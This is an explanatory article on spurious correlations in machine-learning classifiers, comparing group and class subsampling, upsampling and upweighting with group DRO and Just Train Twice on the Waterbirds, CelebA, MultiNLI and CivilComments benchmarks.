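# Group subsampling and class balancing as baselines against spurious correlations

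## What are spurious correlations, and what does it mean to balance a dataset?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between some property of the input and the label that holds in most of the training examples but not in general. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes, often learns such a link because it helps on the training data, and then makes mistakes on inputs where the link doesn't hold. Researchers also call this problem shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the problem can make a model systematically biased and, in medical uses, harm patients.

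Many specialised training methods try to prevent this. A cruder remedy changes the data instead, by discarding or repeating examples until the misleading property no longer predicts the label.

### A bird dataset with a misleading background

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection of bird species and pasted each one onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds (all other birds). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

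So a rule based only on the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly and the other 240 incorrectly.

Real networks do better than this rule but share its weakness. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way until it fitted every training image. On new images it was right 97.3% of the time on average, but only 60.0% of the time on the kind of image where it did worst. Guessing between two classes would give 50%.

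Each example has an input *x*, a class *y* (landbird or waterbird) and a spurious attribute *a* (here, the background). A spurious attribute is a property of the input that is correlated with the class in the training data but does not determine it. The core feature is the part of the input that does determine the class, in this case the bird itself. A group is the set of all examples with the same class and spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training images.

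Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the classifier *f* with the lowest average loss over all *n* training examples, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is:

$$\hat f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Average accuracy weights every example equally, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the examples and waterbirds on land make up 1.2%. A model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

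Worst-group accuracy removes the influence of size. It is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The sum runs over the *n*<sub>*g*</sub> test examples in group *g*, and the indicator **1** equals one for a correct prediction and zero for a wrong one. Some papers report worst-group error, which is one minus worst-group accuracy. The background-only rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

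A practical drawback of the measure is that the worst group is often small. In CelebA, a dataset of faces described below, it is typically blond men, and the test set has only 180 of them, so one photograph moves the score by more than half a percentage point. Waterbirds is less affected because its makers pasted each kind of bird evenly onto the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, which leaves 642 test images of waterbirds on land. When they report *average* accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set, so the figure still reflects the skewed mix the model trained on.

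It also helps to see how much the background contributes to a prediction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat an input as a bundle of core features and attributes, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a class into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

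The first factor is the evidence from the bird itself. The second is how much more common the attribute is in this class than overall, and the third is how common the class is. By their definition, a spurious correlation exists when the second factor is far above one in the training data but equals one in the test data.

The Waterbirds counts illustrate the size of this effect, if we ignore the core features for simplicity. Water is the background in 95.0% of waterbird images and 25.9% of all training images, so the attribute factor is 95.0 / 25.9, or about 3.67. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images. Multiplying that share by the attribute factor gives 85.2%, the share of waterbirds among images with a water background. The same calculation for land gives 1.6%, so the background alone can move the estimate by more than 80 percentage points.

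### The four standard benchmarks

Much of the research on this problem uses Waterbirds and three other datasets with the same layout. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) uses all four as the standard set, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still describes three of them as widely used.

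CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. The skew differs from the one in Waterbirds, where switching the background reverses which class is more likely. In CelebA, "not blond" is the more likely class for both genders, and it is nearly certain for men.

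MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment), or does neither. The people paid to write the sentences tended to use negation when writing contradictions, so the spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Contradictions make up a third of all pairs but 76.1% of the pairs with one of these words. These words appear in only about 7% of all pairs.

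CivilComments consists of comments from online forums, and the task is to flag the toxic ones. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. Of the comments that mention at least one, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others.

The table gives the number of training examples in each group, taken from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024).

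| Benchmark (training examples) | Class | Groups within the class | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795) | Landbird | on land: 3,498 | on water: 184 |
| | Waterbird | on land: 56 | on water: 1,057 |
| CelebA (162,770) | Not blond | female: 71,629 | male: 66,874 |
| | Blond | female: 22,880 | male: 1,387 |
| MultiNLI (206,175) | Contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 |
| | Entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 |
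| | Neither | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 |
| CivilComments, coarse version (269,038) | Not toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 |
| | Toxic | no identity: 12,731 | identity: 17,784 |

Some of these numbers differ in other papers. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives the right counts for Waterbirds but swaps the labels, so landbirds appear to be the rare class. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a split with 3,486 landbirds on land (twelve fewer) and 1,069 waterbirds on water (twelve more).

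The important discrepancy is in CivilComments. The table uses the coarse version, which merges the eight identities into a single yes-or-no attribute. Other papers keep the identities separate. Yang and colleagues, for example, train on 148,304 comments with eight attributes, and their smallest group has 1,003 comments. Worst-group accuracies on the two versions are not comparable.

The classes are uneven too, except in MultiNLI, where they are equal in size. The larger class outnumbers the smaller by about 3.3 to 1 in Waterbirds, 5.7 to 1 in CelebA and 7.8 to 1 in coarse CivilComments.

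### Three ways to balance

Balancing a dataset means making its classes, or its groups, count equally in training. The choice between classes and groups depends largely on labelling effort. Every labelled dataset already records the classes, but balancing the groups also requires a label for the spurious attribute on every training example, so somebody must first suspect the attribute and then annotate it. Balancing only the classes avoids this work but can leave the spurious correlation in place. With equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, about 95% of each would still appear against the usual background.

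Subsampling randomly discards examples until every class, or every group, is the same size as the smallest one. This happens once, before training starts, so training never uses the discarded examples. Idrissi and colleagues abbreviate the class version to SUBY and the group version to SUBG. LaBonte and colleagues call subsampling "subsetting", and other authors call it "downsampling" or "undersampling".

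Upsampling keeps all the data but changes how often each example is used. Networks train on small random batches, and upsampling fills each batch by picking a class (or group) with equal probability, then picking an example from it, so batches are balanced on average. Idrissi and colleagues call this reweighting, abbreviated RWY for classes and RWG for groups.

Upweighting multiplies the loss of rarer examples by a constant and leaves the sampling unchanged. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, divide each example's loss by its group's share of the training set. They also call this reweighting, so that term refers to two procedures. The baseline called upweighting in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds is actually upsampling, because it samples each group with equal probability.

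The loose naming does less harm than one might fear, because upsampling and upweighting have the same objective in expectation. Suppose there are *k* groups and group *g* has *n*<sub>*g*</sub> of the *n* training examples. Upsampling picks the group with probability 1/*k* and then a given example in it with probability 1/*n*<sub>*g*</sub>. The expected loss of a single draw is

$$\sum_{g}\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i$$

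Upweighting averages over all *n* examples with a weight *w*<sub>*g*</sub> on each. If the weight is *n*/(*k n*<sub>*g*</sub>), the average becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}\sum_{i\in g}\frac{n}{k\,n_g}\,\ell_i \;=\; \sum_{g}\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i$$

which is the same expression. Dividing by the group's share, as in the 2020 paper, gives weights *k* times as large. That scales the whole objective by a constant and leaves its minimum where it was. The argument for classes is identical.

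In Waterbirds, upsampling by group draws a particular image of a waterbird on land with probability 1/224, compared with 1/4,795 under ERM. The image is drawn 21.4 times as often, which is also its weight in the formula. An image of a landbird on land is drawn about a third as often as under ERM and has a weight of about a third.

The equality holds only on average, and individual batches differ. In a batch of 32 images, upsampling supplies about eight waterbirds on land. With upweighting, roughly two batches in three contain none, and any such image that does appear carries a large weight. Even so, LaBonte and colleagues found that upsampling and upweighting behaved alike when used to balance classes, and that subsampling behaved differently from both.

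### How much data group subsampling discards

Group subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, so it keeps *k* times that many examples, where *k* is the number of groups. For Waterbirds that is 4 × 56 = 224 of 4,795 images (4.7%), and landbirds on land fall from 3,498 images to 56. CelebA keeps 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 of 162,770 photographs (3.4%), and MultiNLI, with six groups, keeps 6 × 1,521 = 9,126 of about 206,000 pairs (4.4%). Coarse CivilComments keeps a larger share, 4 × 12,731 = 50,924 of 269,038 comments (19%), because its smallest group is nearly 5% of the data.

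In return, subsampling removes the link between background and bird. Before subsampling, 85.2% of images with a water background showed a waterbird (1,057 of 1,241), compared with 1.6% of those with a land background (56 of 3,554). Afterwards, each background has 56 waterbirds and 56 landbirds, so the share is 50% for both. What Yang and colleagues call the attribute factor falls from 3.67 to 1. Label and background are now exactly independent, whichever images the random draw keeps, because the group counts are equal by construction. The accuracy of the rule that looks only at the background falls from 95% to 50% on the training data.

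Balancing the groups makes the class independent only of the labelled attribute. If waterbirds also tended to be larger in the frame, subsampling by background would not remove that correlation.

Subsampling seems to discard far too much data. A network trained on the reduced set learns what a waterbird looks like from 112 pictures instead of 1,113, and what a landbird looks like from 112 instead of 3,682. Sagawa and colleagues, who recommended the procedure in 2020, conceded that it "seems wasteful". *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) points out that it also contradicts the common wisdom in learning theory that expected error falls as the dataset grows. A standard type of guarantee bounds the error of the worst classifier among all those that fit the training data perfectly. With fewer examples, more classifiers fit the data perfectly,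 so the bound can only get worse.

Upsampling and upweighting also give every group equal weight in training, and they keep all 4,795 images. Yet in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, group subsampling did about as well on the worst group as group upsampling, despite discarding 95% of the data. Earlier work on imbalanced data had concluded that reweighting is usually at least as good as subsampling, as one would expect if the extra images carry any information about birds.

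## How do group DRO and Just Train Twice work?

Researchers have mainly compared balancing with two specialised methods. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), introduced in 2019, needs a group label on every training example. Just Train Twice (JTT), introduced in 2021, needs group labels only for validation. Like upsampling, both give rare groups more influence, but they set the weights from a model's losses or mistakes rather than from group sizes.

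### Group DRO

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst of several possible test distributions. Older versions often allowed any distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues thought this could make models too pessimistic, because it includes implausible distributions. They allowed only mixtures of known groups. The worst such mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the objective becomes

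$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters. An equivalent form gives each group a weight *q*<sub>*g*</sub>, with weights that are never negative and add up to one:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g \, L_g(\theta)$$

The inner maximum puts all the weight on the worst group, which gives back the first formula. In training, the weights move towards that maximum gradually while the model tries to reduce the weighted loss. Each update has five steps:

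1. Draw a batch, picking every group with equal probability.
2. Compute the average loss of each group in the batch.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(*η* × loss), where *η* is a step size.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Take a gradient step on the model, with each group's loss multiplied by its new weight.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with weights of 25% each, *η* is 0.5, and the losses are the invented ones in this table.

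| Group | Loss 1 | Weight 1 | Loss 2 | Weight 2 | Loss 3 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 17.7% | 0.2 | 13.4% | 0.3 | 12.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.8 | 25.2% | 0.7 | 24.4% | 0.7 | 27.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.6 | 37.5% | 1.2 | 46.7% | 0.4 | 45.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 19.6% | 0.3 | 15.5% | 0.4 | 15.0% |

In the first update, the weight of waterbirds on land becomes 0.25 × exp(0.5 × 1.6) = 0.556. The four new weights add up to 1.483, so dividing by their sum gives this group a weight of 37.5%. The second update raises it to 46.7%. By the third, the model has improved on this group, and landbirds on water have the highest loss. Their weight rises, but waterbirds on land still have the largest weight, because each weight depends on the sum of the group's losses so far. With a smaller step size, the weights change more slowly. With *η* =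 0.1, the value that Idrissi and colleagues later used, the first update would raise the weight of waterbirds on land to only 27.3%.

Group upsampling would leave all four weights at 25% throughout. Since step 1 already draws the groups equally, group DRO amounts to group upsampling plus a correction that depends on the losses.

Sagawa and colleagues found that the correction added less than 5% to the running time for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data). They also proved that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* steps when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is a global one). Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

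### The need for regularisation

Group DRO did not help much at first. A large network can fit every training example, and then all the group losses are close to zero, so there is no high-loss group left to emphasise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried two kinds of regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. One was a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised that multiple from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI.

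The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with ERM first and group DRO second.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

The paper describes group DRO under standard training as no better than ERM. That fits the results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds the two methods differ by 17 points.

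Regularisation on its own made ERM worse on the images. A strongly regularised network can't fit every training example, and under ERM, errors in the smallest group add the least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of its worst Waterbirds group even in training, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. A later section covers why regularisation matters so much for reweighting in general.

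Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To offset this, Sagawa and colleagues added an adjustment of *C*/√*n*<sub>*g*</sub> to each group's loss, where *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the group's size and *C* is a constant to tune. With *C* = 2, the best value in their Waterbirds runs, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Under the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by about one point.

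Imperfect group labels still improved worst-group accuracy in one CelebA experiment. The researchers replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, lower than the 86.7% with the correct labels but far above ERM's 37.8%.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training example is expensive, and Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, set out to avoid it. In the first stage of their method, a model trains by ERM for a limited number of epochs, *T*. The training examples that it then misclassifies form the error set *E*. In the second stage, a final model trains by ERM on a dataset that contains every example in *E* λ<sub>up</sub> times and every other example once. Its objective is

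$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i \in E}\ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E}\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The method assumes that a briefly trained model relies on the spurious attribute, so the examples it gets wrong are those where the attribute is misleading. If the first model trains for too long, it memorises these examples too, and *E* becomes nearly empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when *T* was between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range.

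JTT adds two hyperparameters to ERM, *T* and λ<sub>up</sub>. Setting λ<sub>up</sub> to 1 gives ERM back. Liu and colleagues tuned both by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so JTT still needs some group labels. When they tuned by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%.

They also checked the assumption using the training group labels, which JTT does not use. On Waterbirds, *E* contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19.1% of *E*. The reported figures imply that *E* had roughly 257 images, with about 136 waterbirds on water, 69 landbirds on water, 49 waterbirds on land and a few landbirds on land. So more than half of the misclassified images showed birds in front of their usual background.

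A recent formula helps to explain this. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derived the share of an error set that comes from groups where the attribute misleads:

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

Here *ρ* is the share of examples where attribute and class match in the usual way, and *ε* is how often the first model's prediction differs from the attribute. For *ρ* = 0.95 and *ε* = 0.02, the formula gives 72%, but the share in JTT's error set was only about 46%. The formula uses the same error rates for both classes, whereas the first JTT model missed about 13% of the waterbirds on water and almost none of the landbirds on land. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was because waterbirds are the rarer class.

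Two further experiments support them. Removing the waterbirds on water from *E* lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while swapping every image in *E* for a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. The particular images hardly mattered, and most of the benefit came from the mix of groups. For instance, upweighting the error set above with λ<sub>up</sub> = 50 would raise waterbirds on land from 1.2% of the training examples to about 14%, and all waterbirds from 23% to about 58%. JTT looks much like an indirect way of balancing both groups and classes, so plain class balancing is an obvious comparison.

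Keeping *E* fixed also helped. When Liu and colleagues recomputed *E* from the final model's current errors, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with recomputation every 10 epochs and 88.6% with recomputation every 50.

The next table shows their main results as worst-group accuracies, with average accuracy in brackets. For CivilComments, they scored all eight identities separately but trained group DRO on the coarse version, because group DRO can't handle overlapping groups.

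| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. *Just Train Twice* gives the figure as 85% in its conference abstract, but the results in its table work out to 75%. The gains over ERM are large in these results, but they nearly disappeared on average when Idrissi and colleagues re-ran both methods. Liu and colleagues also noted that balancing the classes did about as well as group DRO on CivilComments.

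### Their place in recent research

Newer methods outperform group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT) on some benchmarks, but both remain standard baselines. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) calls group DRO the seminal work in its area, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) calls it a representative approach. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compares a newer form of DRO with ERM, group DRO and JTT.

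In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, group DRO usually beat last-layer retraining, which refits only the final layer of a trained network. Group DRO took longer to train, and it generally improved performance less than two newer correction methods.

Garg and colleagues and *SAGE* (2026) both list JTT at 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, the same as its 2021 scores. Other methods now use group DRO as a component. For example, according to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, SSA estimates the missing group labels and then runs group DRO on the estimated groups.

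### When fixed weights reach the same solution

Group DRO changes its group weights throughout training, but ordinary training with fixed weights may produce the same final model. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) examines when it would.

Suppose a model has a single parameter *w* and two groups, A with loss *w*² and B with loss 4(*w* − 1)². The DRO solution is *w* = 2/3, which minimizes the higher of the two losses and makes both equal 0.44. Ordinary training with fixed weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B finds the same model, because the weighted loss is also smallest at *w* = 2/3. Equal weights lead to *w* = 0.8, where A's loss is 0.64 and B's is 0.16.

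Such weights always exist when the losses are convex, under mild technical conditions. Słowik and Bottou extended part of the result to non-convex losses. For a finite number of groups with differentiable losses, they proved that every local minimum of the DRO problem is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of the average loss under some fixed weights. If no weighted average of the groups' gradients were zero, some small step would reduce every group's loss at once, including the highest, so the point could not be a local minimum.

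But a stationary point can also be a maximum, and ordinary training would move away from one. Sagawa and colleagues had already built an example with two data points in which DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights ends at 1.0. Słowik and Bottou replied that the usual DRO algorithms can't find such solutions either, because they too descend a weighted average loss. They concluded that, in practice, running one of these algorithms differs little from training on a well-chosen mixture of the groups. They also expected the bad case to be rare in very large networks. This seems plausible, but they inferred it from earlier work on the shape of network losses and did not test it on the benchmarks.

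They also proved a converse, that any local minimum under fixed weights solves a DRO problem if we subtract a suitable constant from each group's loss before comparing the groups. In the example, the minimum under equal weights solves the DRO problem with constants of 0.64 for A and 0.16 for B. Choosing weights therefore also implicitly sets how much loss to tolerate in each group.

This predicts that balancing can match group DRO if its fixed weights are the right ones. The 2019 paper tested one guess, equal weights, by upsampling groups. Group upsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for group DRO, and 83.3% on CelebA, against 88.9%. Both gaps are about two standard errors or less. On MultiNLI, it reached only 64.8%, below both group DRO at 77.7% and ERM at 66.4%. Sagawa and colleagues suspected that equal sampling had overemphasised the rare group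 there.

The theory doesn't give the right weights in advance. They depend on the model and on the solution, so computing them exactly is as hard as solving the DRO problem. One could search for them with validation data, but that adds a hyperparameter for every group beyond the first.

The theorems also concern the training loss. Once a network fits every example almost perfectly, nearly any weighting gives a loss close to zero, so the argument no longer favours one weighting over another. It also does not distinguish subsampling from upsampling, since both weight the groups equally.

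## Does plain balancing match the specialised methods?

Idrissi and colleagues found that plain balancing matched the specialised methods, to within experimental noise, on three of the four standard benchmarks. On the fourth, MultiNLI, group DRO beat every form of balancing by more than eight points. A later rerun was less favourable to subsampling, and newer methods have higher published scores than either balancing or group DRO, though mostly without a like-for-like comparison.

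### The main experiment

The researchers compared seven methods: ERM, JTT, group DRO, subsampling by class, subsampling by group, upsampling by class, and upsampling by group. For images, they started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For text, they used BERT, a language model already trained on books and the English Wikipedia.

For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of hyperparameters and trained five models per combination, 7,000 in total. The five models differed in the order of the data, the starting values of the last layer and, for subsampling, the choice of examples to keep. All seven methods had the same options for the learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters, much like the ℓ2 penalty). JTT had two extra hyperparameters to tune with the same number of combinations.

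Training ran for 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets. For every method, the researchers kept the hyperparameter combination and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Even ERM therefore used group labels for model selection. A later section covers results without them.

The table shows worst-group test accuracy, as the mean and standard deviation over the five runs.

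| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class upsampling | no | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | no | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
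| Group upsampling | yes | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Group DRO had the highest average, 1.7 points above group subsampling, but its lead came from MultiNLI. Without MultiNLI, group subsampling averaged 82.2%, while group DRO and group upsampling both averaged 81.3%.

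Among the methods that train without group labels, class upsampling beat JTT by 2.1 points. JTT beat ERM by only 0.6 points, compared with about 16 in Liu and colleagues' published results. Most of that change came from ERM, whose average was 12 points higher here. The higher ERM baseline also leaves less room for balancing to improve accuracy. On Waterbirds, group subsampling improved on ERM by 3.6 points, far less than the gaps of 20 points or more in earlier papers would suggest. Its largest gain was 10.5 points, on CivilComments.

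The researchers checked the differences with the Alexander–Govern test, which tests whether several means are equal without assuming equal variances. Among the three methods with group labels, the only significant difference at the 5% level was group DRO's better performance on MultiNLI. Among the other four, the only significant difference was class subsampling's low score on CivilComments, which is discussed in the next section.

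With five runs per method, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. On Waterbirds, group subsampling scored 2.0 points higher than group DRO, but the standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 6 points better. This rules out a large advantage for group DRO on this dataset, but not a small one.

### Training time and tuning

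Group subsampling was the fastest method, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch. Class subsampling took 19 minutes, group upsampling took 33, and ERM, class upsampling and group DRO each took 39. JTT was the slowest at 74. Idrissi and colleagues recommended trying subsampling first, partly because it is fast and partly because it depends less on regularisation.

Time per epoch overstates the saving from group subsampling on Waterbirds, because a subsampled epoch is short and a model may need many more of them. On average, the best group-subsampling models stopped at epoch 175, with 224 images per epoch, and the best group DRO models stopped at epoch 6, with 4,795 images per epoch. Group subsampling therefore processed about 39,000 images and group DRO about 29,000, so subsampling saved nothing. It did save training time on the larger datasets. On CelebA, for example, the best models had processed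 about 45,000 images with group subsampling and 2.5 million with group DRO.

The methods with group labels were also easier to tune. For all three, the best and fifth-best hyperparameter combinations were within 3 points on every dataset. For class upsampling, they differed by 8.0 points on MultiNLI and 15.7 on CivilComments, so someone who can try only a few combinations could easily get a much worse result than the one in the table.

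### Why did group DRO win on MultiNLI?

Idrissi and colleagues offered a conjecture as an explanation. Negation words help a classifier on only a small part of the data, so a model must learn other features anyway to reach high accuracy. Balancing completely removes the link between negation and contradiction, and they argued that this does more harm than good when the link matters so little. Subsampling discards most of the sentence pairs. Upsampling, they argued, has a similar effect when training stops early, because the model has then seen only some of the common pairs. Group DRO can adjust its weights and so apply a gentler correction.

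The first part fits the data. Only 7% of MultiNLI pairs contain one of the negation words. In the other three datasets, at least a quarter of the examples have the less common value of the spurious attribute.

But the spurious cue in MultiNLI is strong, though rare. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, compared datasets by their highest attribute factor, the ratio of an attribute's frequency within a class to its frequency overall. It is 3.67 for Waterbirds, 2.28 for MultiNLI, 1.62 for CelebA and 1.45 for CivilComments. By this measure, the MultiNLI cue is stronger than those in CelebA and CivilComments, where balancing kept up with group DRO.

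The argument about lost data is less convincing for upsampling. The best group-upsampling models on MultiNLI stopped after about two epochs, by which time equal sampling would have drawn roughly 64% of the pairs in the largest group at least once. Group subsampling keeps 2.3% of those pairs, yet the two methods scored within a point of each other. If the loss of data explained both results, upsampling should have done clearly better.

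The only other evidence is a single example, which the researchers labelled as cherry-picked. It pairs a sentence in which the narrator remembers who brought the coffee with one in which the narrator forgets. The model trained with group DRO correctly classified the pair as a contradiction, and its prediction depended heavily on the word "remembering". The models trained with balancing misclassified the pair. The example is consistent with the idea that balancing left the models with fewer useful features, but it can't establish a general pattern.

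A simpler possibility is that equal weights are wrong for this dataset, as Sagawa and colleagues suspected in 2019. Searching for better fixed weights would test this, but Idrissi and colleagues tried only equal weights.

### A rerun with different results

Two of the same researchers later reran several of these methods for *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023). The paper mainly tests XRM, a way to infer groups without human labels. XRM trains two networks on different halves of the data and treats an example as belonging to a minority if either network gets it wrong. For comparison, the researchers also trained ERM, both forms of group balancing and group DRO with the human labels, and averaged ten runs of each.

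| Method, with human group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (labels for tuning only) | 66.4 | 55.1 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 66.9 |
| Group upsampling | 87.3 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 73.4 | 78.7 |
| Group subsampling | 87.1 | 83.9 | 52.4 | 71.1 | 73.6 |
| Group DRO | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's average is the same as before, and group upsampling's is almost the same. Group subsampling's is five points lower because its score on MultiNLI fell from 68.9% to 52.4%. On the other three datasets, group DRO now averages 82.9% and group subsampling 80.7%, a gap due mostly to CelebA. The small advantage that subsampling had on those datasets in the first experiment did not recur.

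The rerun also produced different results on MultiNLI. Group upsampling was only 2.1 points behind group DRO, down from 8.4, while subsampling was 21 points behind. Subsampling's deficit seems to come more from discarding 96% of the sentence pairs than from balancing in general, which supports one half of the earlier conjecture and weakens the other. The 16-point drop in subsampling's own score is harder to explain, since the dataset was the same and the two teams shared members.

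Subsampling was also sensitive to how the groups were drawn. With the groups that XRM inferred, it reached 72.0% on MultiNLI but only 44.6% on CivilComments. Group DRO scored about 72% on both. This instability isn't surprising, because subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, and an unlucky grouping can make that group very small.

With human labels, group subsampling and group DRO had close results on two further image datasets. On MetaShift, where cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, group subsampling reached 77.0% and group DRO 80.3%. On ImagenetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, group subsampling reached 78.8% and group DRO 78.2%.

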